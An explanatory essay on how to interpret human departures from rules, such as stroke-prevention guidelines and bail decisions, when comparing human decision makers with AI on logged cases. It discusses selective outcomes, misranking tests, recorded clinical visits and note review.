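# Error or unrecorded information: how to read human departures from a rule when comparing people with AI

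## What a human departure from the rule can mean

To test whether an AI system decides better than people do, evaluators often take logs of past human decisions, such as hospital charts, recorded drives or raters' comparisons of AI responses, and run the AI on the same cases. The results are hard to interpret where the AI followed a guideline, a traffic rule or an instruction and the person did something else. The person may have made a mistake, or may have acted on something they saw that was never logged.

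Suppose an 81-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form and so raises the risk of stroke. For patients at high risk of stroke, guidelines recommend an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely and bleeding more likely. Her recorded risk is well over the guideline's threshold, but the doctor sends her home without the drug. An AI that reads the same chart prescribes it. An evaluator who uses the guideline as the answer key will mark the doctor wrong and the AI right.

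A departure from the rule will often be an error. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, combined data on doctors' treatment choices with estimates, from eight randomised trials, of how much the treatment helps different patients. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes. But this analysis could only account for differences that somebody had measured. *Thromboprophylaxis for Patients with High-risk Atrial Fibrillation and Flutter*, a study of emergency patients, found a documented reason for withholding the drug at discharge in 139 of 227 cases (61.2%). The most common reasons were that the decision was left to the patient's outpatient doctor, a perceived risk of bleeding, the patient's refusal, and a return to normal rhythm. The charts of the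 other 88 patients recorded no reason, but their doctors may still have had one.

### Terms and notation

The *rule* is the guideline, threshold, traffic rule or rating instruction that the AI applies to what is in the *record*. The record, written X, is the data about a case that the AI and the evaluator both have. A *departure* is a logged case in which the human did something other than what the rule prescribes. *Unrecorded information*, written U, is what the human could perceive about the case that is not in the record, such as a patient's unsteady walk or a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. A *justified departure* is one that was the better choice given everything the human could know at the time, both X and U. A good outcome does not make a departure justified. For example, a doctor who withheld a stroke-prevention drug for a bad reason did not choose well, even if the patient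 happened not to have a stroke.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) write the outcome of a case as Y = f(X, U) + ε₁ and the expert's judgment of it as Ŷ = f̂(X, U) + ε₂. The function f is how the facts X and U produce the outcome, f̂ is how the expert turns them into a judgment, and the two ε terms are noise. An algorithm gets only X, so an expert can disagree with it because of U, because f̂ weighs X badly, or because of ε₂. All three look the same in a log.

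It is hard to tell from outcomes whether a departure was an error or reflected unrecorded information, because the log shows only what followed the choice made, not what would have followed the other choice. This is the problem of *selective outcomes*. If the woman of 81 goes without the drug and has no stroke in the next year, nobody learns whether she would have bled on it. Machine-learning researchers call a form of this the selective labels problem. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a problem in which past human decisions leave some outcomes unobserved.

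A human decision can also prevent the outcome that would have shown it was right. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses a study in which clinicians did poorly at predicting violence on a psychiatric ward. One possible defence is that staff took precautions with the patients the clinicians had flagged, and that this prevented the violence. Dawes, Faust and Meehl were unimpressed by this defence because nobody had produced data for it and its users had to invent a new story for each study. Their objection is fair, but an evaluator with a log of real decisions still has to check whether those decisions changed the outcomes.

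### Five readings of one departure

At least five things could explain why the woman left without a prescription, and several of them can be true at once.

The doctor may have known something that was not in the chart. For example, the patient may have nearly fallen twice between the chair and the door, and the doctor may have feared what a fall would do to her on an anticoagulant. Similarly, a driver who brakes well short of a green light may have seen a ball roll out from behind a hedge that blocked the car's sensors. Some organisations deliberately give their workers information that they withhold from an algorithm. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, the agency limited its algorithm to a family's history and left current concerns to its workers, which may have helped the workers and the algorithm complement each other.

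A human departure from the rule can also be an error made with information that both sides had. A driver who does 45 in a 30 zone, with the sign in plain view, can't appeal to unrecorded information. Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, gives a subtler example, which Dawes and colleagues summarise. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated each slide's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A statistical formula that used the pathologists' ratings did predict survival, modestly, which shows that they had recorded useful information but combined it badly.

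A human can also be right to depart from a rule when both sides have the same information, because the rule may ignore some of it. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* that trials usually exclude higher-risk patients and that guidelines often don't address complicated ones. Yet a fifth of the beneficiaries of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, have five or more chronic conditions. An AI that applies a stroke guideline to such a patient may be going beyond the evidence that supports the guideline. A doctor who departs from it could be right without knowing anything the AI doesn't, since both have the patient's conditions on record.

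People also depart from a rule because they want something other than what the rule is meant to achieve. The patient may have refused the drug after seeing a sister bleed while taking it. A rater told to prefer the more helpful of two answers may mark one down for its preachy tone, and no further fact about the two answers would change that verdict. Differences in aims can be hard to separate from missing facts. The ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* gives travel plans as a possible reason to prescribe an antibiotic for borderline sinusitis. The trip is unrecorded information, but how much risk of a ruined holiday justifies an unnecessary antibiotic is a question of values.

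Some departures are noise, as when a rater shown the same pair of answers on Monday and Thursday picks a different one each time. Noise in this sense can have a cause, as long as the cause is unrelated to the merits of the case. For example, Alur and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan's finding that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

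Sometimes the person followed the rule and the log is wrong or incomplete. If an outpatient doctor prescribed the anticoagulant a week later, a log that covers only the emergency department will show the patient as untreated. Similarly, a car's map may have last year's speed limit, which makes a driver who is obeying the current limit appear to be speeding.

An evaluator who has only the choices provably cannot tell these readings apart. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as notes, video, a second opinion, or outcomes.

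### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic statement of this problem in 1954, and Grove and Meehl (1996) retell it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 for Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a femur a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Keeping the 0.84 estimate would be absurd. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but in this case a broken leg decides the outcome. Such facts matter despite being rare, because there are many kinds of them and together they may affect a good number of people.

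Clinicians liked the broken-leg story, but Meehl warned that people think they see such exceptions too often. Grove and Meehl explain that overriding the prediction is safe in the original case because anyone can see the cast and everyone agrees on how a hip cast affects an evening out. When a parole board sets aside a statistical prediction because a prisoner seems to have reformed, both the supposed fact and its link to the outcome are doubtful. The problem is made worse because people remember the time they were right to override the formula and forget the times they were wrong.

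### A thousand cases

A comparison between a human and an AI can depend heavily on how the evaluator reads the human's departures from the rule. Suppose a log contains 1,000 cases. In 900 of them the human did what the rule prescribes, and both the human and the AI were right. In the other 100 the human departed from the rule, and exactly one side was right each time. An evaluator who counts every departure as an error gives the human 90% and the AI 100%. The AI is certain to get 100% under this method because the evaluator is using the rule it follows as the answer key.

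Now suppose that 60 of the 100 departures were justified. The human was then right in 960 cases and the AI in 940, so their true accuracy rates are 96% and 94%, and the ranking is reversed.

| Justified departures (of 100) | Human right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 40 | 94% | 96% |
| 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 60 | 96% | 94% |

If j of the 100 departures are justified, the human is right 900 + j times and the AI 900 + (100 − j) times. The human's score minus the AI's is 2j − 100, so the human comes out ahead if more than half of the departures are justified, and the AI does if fewer than half are. The 900 cases where they agree do not affect the difference, and would not even if both had got some of them wrong.

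Grove and Meehl used the same arithmetic in reverse, inferring from overall results how often human departures were right. In their tally of 136 studies comparing human judgment with a formula or other mechanical procedure, the procedure did clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the humans did clearly better in 8, although they had extra information in most of the studies. If the humans' departures from the procedure had been right more often than not, the humans would have done better overall. They seldom did, so this cannot usually have been the case.

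That is a strong prior against the generous reading, but it applies to departures in bulk, as Grove and Meehl were careful to note. Some departures rest on a special fact. In others, the human gave shared facts the wrong weights or applied the weights inconsistently, and a large number of these could outweigh a smaller number of good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the 100 departures rest on a special fact and the human is right in 24 of them, while the other 70 come from bad weights or inconsistency and the human is right in 21. The human is then right in 45 departures and scores 94.5% overall, against the rule's 95.5%. If the hospital forbade the 30 special-fact departures, the human's score would fall to 92.7%. If it forbade the other 70 instead, the score would rise to 97.3%, higher than either the human's or the rule's score alone. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no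 study that had measured how often special-fact departures are right.

Later work suggests that people can sometimes pick the right cases for departing from a rule. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. The workers followed the tool less often when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their departures were therefore not random, but we can't tell from this whether more than half of them were right.

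Real comparisons also may not fit the example's assumption that exactly one side is right. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared an AI with doctors at a virtual urgent care clinic where patients first answer questions in a structured chat. According to the summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the AI and the doctors agreed in 56.8% of visits. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendation better in 20.8% of visits, the doctor's better in 11.3%, and the two equal in 67.9%. If every visit with agreement counts as equal, then neither side was better in about a quarter of the disagreements. ACSH notes that the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. The AI did better at care that follows guidelines, while Zeltzer and colleagues found the doctors better at adapting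 to information that changed during the consultation. This is roughly what one would expect if U builds up while doctor and patient talk.

Suppose the human wins, 96% to 94%. Dawes and colleagues argue that when one side's information includes all of the other's, only a win for the side with less information is unambiguous. A doctor who had X and U may have beaten an AI that had only X purely because of U, and the AI might have won if someone had entered U in the chart. The result is a reason to keep the doctor for now, or to record more information, but it isn't evidence that the doctor reasons better.

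Results in which a human does worse than an algorithm need similar care. Alur and colleagues give a toy model in which the outcome is X + U plus noise. The algorithm predicts X. The expert sees both quantities but registers only their signs, and predicts sign(X) + sign(U) plus their own noise. Ignoring noise, if X = 3 and U = −0.5, the outcome is 2.5, the algorithm predicts 3 and the expert predicts 0. Over many cases, this expert can be much less accurate than the algorithm and still contribute the sign of U, which no algorithm could extract from X.

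### The order of work

An evaluator should first check the departures against the existing record. Some will turn out to be logging errors, and for others the facts in X will already show whether the human was right to depart from the rule. This check takes little effort and leaves fewer cases that require interviewing a doctor or watching hours of video.

The next step is to try to recover what the human saw, using free-text notes, recordings, or qualified reviewers. This should happen before anyone looks at outcomes, because a reviewer who knows that the patient later had a stroke will struggle to judge what the doctor could have known at the time. The evaluator can then test departures against outcomes, keeping in mind that the outcomes are selective. The patients who went without the drug were not a random sample, and their doctors may have withheld it for reasons that also affect how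 they fared.

Even after all of this, the evaluator will be unable to tell whether some departures are errors or reflect unrecorded information. The evaluator has no value of j to use in the calculation for those departures, and has to choose a scoring rule that does not implicitly assume one.

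## Working out what the record can and cannot settle

The existing record cannot by itself separate an error from a good use of unrecorded information, but with enough cases and the right assumptions it can show that a person makes mistakes.

### Two stories, one log

Suppose 100 patients with atrial fibrillation have identical records, and the guideline recommends an anticoagulant for all of them. A doctor treats 70 and leaves 30 untreated. Over the next year, 7 of the 70 treated patients and 6 of the 30 untreated ones have a stroke or a serious bleed. (The numbers are invented.)

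In one story, the doctor saw a reason not to give the drug to each of the 30, such as bruises from recent falls that nobody charted. If she had treated them, 12 would have had a stroke or a bleed instead of 6. In the other story, she chose haphazardly, prescribing on quiet shifts and forgetting on busy ones. The 30 were then no different from the 70, so if she had treated them, 3 would have had a stroke or a bleed, the same 10% rate as the treated patients.

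An AI that follows the guideline treats all 100. In the first story its patients have 7 + 12 = 19 strokes and bleeds against the doctor's 13, and in the second they have 7 + 3 = 10. The doctor is clearly better than the AI in the first story and somewhat worse in the second, but the log is the same in both. Even a log of 100,000 such patients couldn't show which story is true, because it would make the three recorded rates more precise without adding the rate that the untreated patients would have had on the drug.

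*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies how to judge an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when outcomes are visible only for some people. Without restrictions on how those people were selected, the data yield only a range of answers. The answer becomes exact if, among people with the same record, whether an outcome is visible is unrelated to what the outcome is. In the doctor's case, this means assuming that the departures from the rule were haphazard. Evaluators who use treated patients to estimate how untreated patients with matching charts would have done on a drug are therefore assuming that the doctor saw nothing relevant beyond the chart.

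Aims complicate things further once the records differ. If the doctor treats her 70-year-olds and leaves her 85-year-olds untreated, she may be underestimating the benefit at 85, or she may think a bleed is worse for a frail patient than the guideline's authors did. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a related result about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. They showed that the same behaviour can be split into aims and a method of pursuing them in more than one way. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some simple splits are badly wrong about what the person wants. Observers need some assumptions about aims from outside the data.

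### When any pattern of choices has an excuse

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, a working paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024, Rambachan (2022) worked out when a log can show that someone predicts badly. The main example is bail. A judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant before trial, knowing the charge and criminal history (X) and whatever else comes up in the courtroom (U). The log later shows whether a released defendant came to court, but it can't show whether a detained defendant would have.

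Let a be the harm of releasing someone who then fails to appear, and b the harm of detaining someone who would have appeared, scaled so that a + b = 1. If the chance of a failure to appear is p, the average harm is pa from releasing and (1 − p)b from detaining. Releasing is better when pa < (1 − p)b, which simplifies to p < b. A judge who predicts accurately therefore releases people whose risk is below the cut-off b and detains those above it. Judges who dislike needless detention have a high cut-off.

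By Rambachan's definition, a judge makes *systematic prediction mistakes* if accurate beliefs about the risk that goes with each record cannot explain the judge's choices, whatever unrecorded information U the judge had and whichever of the allowed aims the judge pursued. Showing that a judge makes such mistakes requires further assumptions.

If every recorded characteristic may affect what the judge wants, the cut-off can differ for every kind of record. A judge could have a high cut-off for people with three missed court dates and a low one for people with none, and so release the first group and detain the second, even though this looks perverse. This explanation requires only that, among people with the same record, those detained could have been at least as risky as those released.

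If the missing outcomes may take any value, another possible explanation for the judge's decisions is that every person the judge detained would have failed to appear, and the judge could tell. This is far-fetched, but nothing in the log contradicts it.

A doctor's choices are even harder to judge, because a drug changes the outcome, whereas detention in this model only hides it. Rambachan covers such choices in an appendix. Judging them depends on how much difference the drug makes, but the log lacks the results the 30 untreated patients would have had with the drug and the results the 70 treated patients would have had without it. Both excuses also apply here.

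### Two assumptions that make a test possible

To rule out the first excuse, the evaluator needs an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some recorded characteristics affect the decision maker's predictions but not their aims. For example, the evaluator might assume that a doctor considers a bleed equally bad in patients with and without diabetes. Diabetes could then change her estimate of the stroke risk but not her cut-off. Rambachan suggests defending the assumption with earlier research or with what the law permits, or running the analysis under several versions of it. Running several versions takes little extra work and shows readers how much the results depend on the assumption chosen.

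To remove the second excuse, we need *bounds* on the missing outcomes, meaning the lowest and highest values they could have. These can come from *quasi-random assignment*, where a case reaches a particular decision maker almost by chance, for instance through a court rota.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge share a rota, so they see the same mix of defendants. Among defendants with one kind of record, the lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100, and 18 of them fail to appear. We don't know how many of the other 10 would have appeared, so between 18 and 28 of the 100 would fail to appear if the court released everyone. The strict judge releases 60 out of 100, and 9 of them fail to appear. Because the two judges see similar defendants, 18 to 28 of the strict judge's 100 would also fail to appear if everyone were released. Between 9 and 19 of those would be among the 40 detained,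 a rate of 22.5% to 47.5%. Without the lenient judge's data, the range would be 0% to 100%.

This calculation allows the two judges to have different aims and to notice different things. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used quasi-random assignment in New York to estimate the average risk of misconduct for each race as a single number instead of a range. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. Rambachan warns that such estimates extrapolate from one judge to another, and may depend on the method of extrapolation if no judge is extremely lenient.

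### The misranking test

Suppose the strict judge also released some defendants with the same age and type of charge but a different kind of record, and 55% of them failed to appear. If only age and charge may affect the judge's aims, both groups face the same cut-off. That cut-off must be at least 55%, because the judge released people with an average risk of 55%, but it can be at most 47.5%, because the judge detained people with an average risk of at most 47.5%. No cut-off meets both conditions, and the judge has ranked the two groups in the wrong order of risk.

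Unrecorded information cannot excuse this. Whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, each person released should have been below the cut-off given everything the judge knew, and so the average for the released should be below it too. In the same way, the average for the detained should be above it. The test therefore checks, among defendants who share the characteristics that may affect aims, that

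highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper bound in any detained group.

Rambachan proves that if a judge's choices meet this condition, some combination of cut-offs and unrecorded information would explain them. So for aims of this kind, no other test using the same data and assumptions could detect more errors.

However, passing the test is weak evidence of skill. The doctor who chose haphazardly among 100 identical patients would pass, because someone who considers a choice a toss-up can choose either option without predicting badly. Failing the test shows that a pattern of choices contains mistakes, but not which choices were wrong.

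### What the test found in New York

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest bail judges in New York City, who heard 243,118 of the cases in the sample between November 2008 and November 2013. This was still too little data to compare every combination of recorded characteristics, since there were 134,062 combinations with about four cases each. Rambachan instead trained a model on other judges' releases to predict failures to appear and sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The test compared released defendants in the riskier half with detained defendants in the safer half.

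The share of the 25 judges who failed the test varied with the assumption about which characteristics may affect their aims. It was 20% for race and age, 32% for race and the seriousness of the charge, and 24% for race alone or no characteristics. These figures include a correction for testing many judges at once, without which 48% to 56% failed. The headline finding in the published version, Rambachan (2024), is that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, and this is therefore a cautious lower limit. In the working paper, the finding rests on five of the 25 busiest judges, out of 265 in the sample.

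Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report that at least 64% of judges failed the test for prediction mistakes when the outcome included re-arrest as well as failure to appear. Every judge's largest misranking involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest bands, and all the judges passed in the middle bands. The judges who failed treated very safe and very risky defendants as more alike than they were.

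The result depends on the assumption that unrecorded information can change a judge's predictions but not what the judge wants. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn about in court but which the data omit. A judge may be reluctant to detain a defendant who is the only carer for a small child, and that defendant may also be more likely to miss a court date. If there were many such defendants, a judge could fail the test while predicting accurately.

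Two other weaknesses are smaller. Checks on whether the rota assigned cases by chance came out well overall but not for young Black defendants. New York reformed its bail system in 2019, so the figures may not describe its judges today.

### Why finding mistakes does not settle who should decide

Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed, scoring the judges' decisions and the algorithm's by the failures to appear and needless detentions they led to. Since nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, Rambachan compared the worst score for each that was compatible with the data.

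Automating all the decisions of the judges who had failed the test improved this worst-case score at most of the weights Rambachan tried. But when a needless detention counted for between 0.3 and 0.8 times as much as releasing someone who then fails to appear, full automation left the score unchanged or lowered it, by as much as 25%. Automating those judges' decisions only for defendants in the extreme bands never lowered the score, and raised it by up to 20%.

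A likely reason is that these judges had useful unrecorded information about the defendants in the middle, which full automation would lose. Replacing some of the judges who passed the test could also lower the score. So a person can make provable mistakes and still be worth keeping for many of their cases.

### Which of two is better informed?

The misranking test looks for mistakes in one person's choices. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks instead whether an observer can tell which of two parties knows more, when one knows everything the other knows and something more. One party is a decision maker, whose choices take effect, and the other is an adviser, who only makes recommendations. The observer sees the choices, the recommendations and the result of the option the decision maker chose. In a log of past decisions, the human is the decision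 maker and an AI run on the same cases is the adviser.

Babichenko counts this extra knowledge only if it leads to better choices. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) likewise argues that a human may have information that improves a prediction without ever changing the best action. For example, a doctor may notice a tremor that raises her estimate of the bleeding risk from 2% to 3%, but the anticoagulant may still be the right choice.

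The case closest to a log is when both parties choose what they think best. Babichenko gives an example with a safe option that always pays 2 and a risky option that pays either 1 or 3. The risky option is better if the chance of a 3 is above one half. The table shows two situations that produce the same log. In each, the chance of a 3 is based on everything the better-informed party knows.

| Share of cases | What the log shows | Chance of a 3 if the AI knows more | Chance of a 3 if the human knows more |
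|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Both choose the safe option | 0% | 40% |
| One third | Human chooses safe, AI recommends risky | 80% | 40% |
| One third | Both choose risky, which pays 3 in 80% of cases | 80% | 80% |

The human and the AI disagree only in the middle row. There, the risky option would have yielded 2.6 on average if the AI knows more and 1.8 if the human does. The AI is right in only one of these situations, but the human took the safe option, so nobody saw what the risky one would have yielded. Everything else in the log is also the same in both situations, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart.

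The observer can do better if both parties are trying to win. Babichenko assumes that each wants only to be picked by the observer as the better informed, and considers tests that average the scores from every round. If the two choose simultaneously, one such test works. With two options, the decision maker gains the payoff when the choices match and loses it when they differ. To avoid losing on average, the decision maker has to mix the options in proportions that depend on what each is worth, and an adviser who knows more about what they are worth can exploit a wrong mix.

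This test makes decisions much worse. If everyone knows that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1, the decision maker will choose the option that pays 9 only one time in ten. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee the decision maker more than half of the achievable welfare, and a coin flip would already achieve half.

If one party chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test works in general. With one safe and one risky option, a test exists if the adviser goes first but not if the decision maker does. When the decision maker goes first and picks the safe option, the adviser may know that this was a mistake but can't prove it, because the risky option's result stays hidden.

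These positive results don't help an evaluator who has only an old log. The doctors in it were trying to treat patients, not to outscore a later AI, so the example in the table applies. The theorems are more useful for designing new studies. Babichenko notes that identification becomes easy if the two parties take turns as decision maker, or if both forecast the result of the option actually chosen. In a hospital, the doctor and the AI could each state the chance of a stroke or a bleed under the treatment the doctor had picked, and the evaluator could later compare their squared errors. This wouldn't settle everything, because real doctors and AIs each know things the other doesn't, and a doctor can notice an important fact and still forecast badly.

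### What breaks the tie

Some of the evidence missing from a log may already exist elsewhere. For example, hospital records can show which patients had a heart attack after a doctor decided not to test them.

| What breaks the tie | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered information | Notes, recordings or interviews move facts from U into X, so reviewers can judge individual departures | Hours of qualified reviewers' time; some facts were never written down, and memories fade |
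| Outcomes of those left out | Follow-up shows what happened to people the decision maker did not test or treat | Linked records and months or years of waiting; the result they would have had with treatment stays unknown |
| Quasi-random assignment | Cases from more lenient colleagues put bounds on the missing outcomes, as in Rambachan's test | A real rota, decision makers who differ in leniency, and thousands of cases each; the results concern groups of cases, not single ones |
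| Assumptions about aims | Fixing which characteristics may affect aims makes misrankings count as mistakes | No new data, but readers who reject the assumption can reject the result; running several versions helps |
| Forecasts made at the time | Both sides predict the result of the option chosen, so the log can test both predictions | Little money, but only a new study can collect them; forecasting skill can hide a difference in information |

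## Recovering what the clinician saw

An evaluator who wants to know why a doctor departed from a guideline may have up to four kinds of evidence. From roughly strongest to weakest, they are a recording of the visit, the doctor's free-text notes, a reason the doctor gave at the time, and a later chart review by other clinicians. A recording includes what the patient and doctor said, even if the doctor didn't think it mattered. Notes and stated reasons include only what the doctor chose to write down, and a later reviewer adds judgment but usually no new facts about the patient.

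### Recordings of the visit

The physician Saul Weiner, the psychologist Alan Schwartz and their colleagues record medical visits to find out whether doctors notice circumstances in patients' lives that should change their treatment. They call such a circumstance a *contextual factor*, and a clue to it a *contextual red flag*. If a patient's diabetes gets worse because he can't afford his insulin, the rising blood sugar is the red flag and the cost is the factor. A doctor who responds by raising his insulin dose makes a *contextual error*. A contextual factor is unrecorded information until someone writes it down.

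In *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver, 2010), actors posed as patients in nearly 400 visits to more than 100 internists. They worked from four scripts, with variants that added a medical complication, a contextual one, or both. Health Data Management's *Are Contextual Errors Really A Mystery?* describes a script in which a 43-year-old man with asthma, who takes a low dose of an expensive brand-name inhaler, mentions that things have been tough since he lost his job. Telling him to take more of the same drug counted as an error. Because the researchers wrote the scripts, they knew exactly what there was to find out, which is never true of real patients.

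The doctors produced error-free plans in 73% of the uncomplicated visits, 22% of those with a contextual complication, and 9% of those with both a contextual and a medical complication. They asked about 51% of the contextual red flags and 63% of the medical ones, according to *Contextual and biomedical errors in medicine* (2010), a blog post on the study. A doctor who never learns about the lost job knows no more about it than an AI reading the chart. This holds even if the doctors aren't to blame. The columnist at Health Data Management thought the test was unfair to them, because they get six to eight minutes with a patient, and a patient who can't afford a drug should say so.

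The team then studied real patients in *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013). At two clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), 774 patients of 139 trainee doctors agreed to carry a hidden recorder into their appointments. The doctors had consented to the study but did not know which patients were recording. One coder searched each chart for red flags, such as two missed appointments in four months. Two others, working independently, each wrote down the question a doctor ought to ask about the red flag, then listened to the recording to check whether the doctor asked something close to it. Writing the question first made it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the doctor had said was good enough.

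The recordings contained 548 red flags, and the doctors asked about 177 of them (32%). They asked about nearly half of the lapses in taking medication but only 17% of the missed appointments. For 208 red flags, the patient revealed a contextual factor, either when the doctor asked or unprompted. The doctor adapted the plan to that factor in 123 of these cases (59%) and did not in the other 85.

These results weaken the assumption that a doctor who met the patient must have known more than the chart holds. They also show a kind of error that evaluators will miss if they review only departures from the rule. If a doctor hears that a patient can't afford a drug and raises the dose anyway, as the guideline recommends, the log shows that the doctor followed the rule. An AI that recommends the same dose from the chart will agree with the doctor even though both are wrong.

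Weiner and colleagues also checked whether the red flags later improved, using a coder who did not know how the doctor had done. Among the 157 cases with available outcomes, the problem improved in 68 of 96 (71%) where the doctor had adapted the plan and 28 of 61 (46%) where the doctor had not. Patients were not randomly assigned to adapted plans, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the patients. The gap also varied by problem. Missed appointments improved in 11 of 13 cases with an adapted plan and 4 of 11 without one, but all 17 patients with high blood pressure improved whatever the plan, perhaps because any fall in blood pressure counted as improvement.

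*Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap in a later, larger VA programme. It analysed 4,496 recorded visits with 666 clinicians, many of whom were receiving feedback on earlier recordings. The red flags improved after 73% of adapted plans and 46% of the others. Most patients could choose whether to hide the recorder, and clinicians who saw it were no more likely to ask about red flags than those who did not. Evaluators can therefore probably record openly without changing this behaviour much.

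Deciding whether a doctor "addressed" a problem is a judgment, so it matters how often coders agree. Researchers usually report this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the 2013 study, the two listeners agreed on 85% of coding decisions, with a kappa of 0.69. This implies that they would have agreed about 52% of the time by chance, so they achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

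Recordings have gaps too. If the doctor didn't ask and the patient didn't volunteer anything, the coders had no proof that a contextual factor existed and left the case out, so the true number was probably higher. Audio also misses what the doctor saw, and might not capture the 81-year-old woman nearly falling on her way to the door. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study, specialists described 25 cases in which they had taken a patient's circumstances into account. The clue came from something said in 72% of these cases and from non-verbal signs in 12%. This suggests audio would catch most of what doctors notice, but the specialists were relying on memory, and a doctor may not remember an impression of frailty as a separate clue.

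### Free-text notes

Few hospitals record visits, but nearly all keep notes, which are poor evidence of what a doctor overlooked. As Weiner says in *Doctors often miss nonmedical clues in patient visits* (O'Reilly, 2013), "No physician is going to document something that they've missed." In the insulin example, the doctor would write that the patient's diabetes was badly controlled and that the dose had gone up, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong.

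Clinical notes are especially useful evidence about departures from a guideline, because a doctor who knowingly departs from one has a reason to explain why. At one academic clinic, researchers used software to score the care of 517 patients with heart failure from the coded fields of their records, then read the notes for each apparent failure. Among patients who also had atrial fibrillation, the share scored as receiving proper care with warfarin, an anticoagulant, rose from 70.4% to 93.6%. Reading the notes eliminated nearly four-fifths of the apparent failures, mainly because doctors had written down an accepted reason for not prescribing the drug. In a larger project on coronary artery disease, reviewers read 592 records that software had marked as failures and found a valid exception or an overlooked prescription in 74.6%.

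An evaluator who scored these doctors from coded data alone would therefore have been wrong about most of their departures. Both projects concerned drugs with well-known contraindications, so the proportion may be lower for decisions where acceptable exceptions are harder to list. The result also depends on whether the AI gets the notes as well as the coded fields. If it does, the written reasons are part of X, and an AI that recommends warfarin despite them has made an error.

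*Building a better quality measure* (Kerr, Smith and colleagues, 2003) described a way to include such reasons in the score. A simple measure for patients with diabetes counts how many have LDL cholesterol of 130 mg/dL or more. The paper's "tightly linked" measure gives credit if the level is below 130 or if the doctor responded appropriately to a high one, which can mean withholding a drug that would be unsafe for that patient.

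A comparison of records with audio recordings suggests that an evaluator can treat a written reason as good evidence but can infer little when the notes give none. The comparison appears in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review. When doctors had given advice about smoking, the record mentioned it only 31% of the time, and for alcohol counselling only 29%. When they had not given the advice, the record correctly lacked it in 99% of cases for smoking and 100% for alcohol.

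Other comparisons have found errors in what doctors do write. *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared doctors' notes with concealed recordings of 105 visits by actors posing as patients. It found 455 omissions or incomplete entries, and 181 entries for things that had not happened. Many notes also contain text that software fills in automatically, such as a list of normal examination findings. A reviewer should give this text less weight than a sentence the doctor wrote about the particular patient.

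Records often omit the kind of fact that matters for the 81-year-old woman. According to *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information*, clinicians often don't assess how well patients function in daily life, and when they do, they often don't record it.

### Reasons given at the time

Hospitals can ask doctors for their reasons at the time of the decision. Stephen Persell and colleagues studied such a system in 2008, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, a news report on their work. When a patient's care fell short of one of 16 quality measures, the software alerted the doctor, who could enter a medical reason or a patient's reason for an exception. A panel reviewed 650 exceptions that doctors had entered as medical. In 36, the reason wasn't medical. The panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. In 78 of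 the 650, the doctor had written that the patient didn't have the diagnosis that triggered the alert, so the mistake was in the record.

Easy cases explain part of the high rate. Preventive care accounted for 336 of the 614 exceptions, and the panel found only two of those inappropriate. Among the 278 that concerned heart disease, heart failure or diabetes, 17 were inappropriate and 20 uncertain, which leaves a still high 87% appropriate. But the sample contains only departures for which a doctor entered a reason, and doctors with no good reason may have ignored the alert instead.

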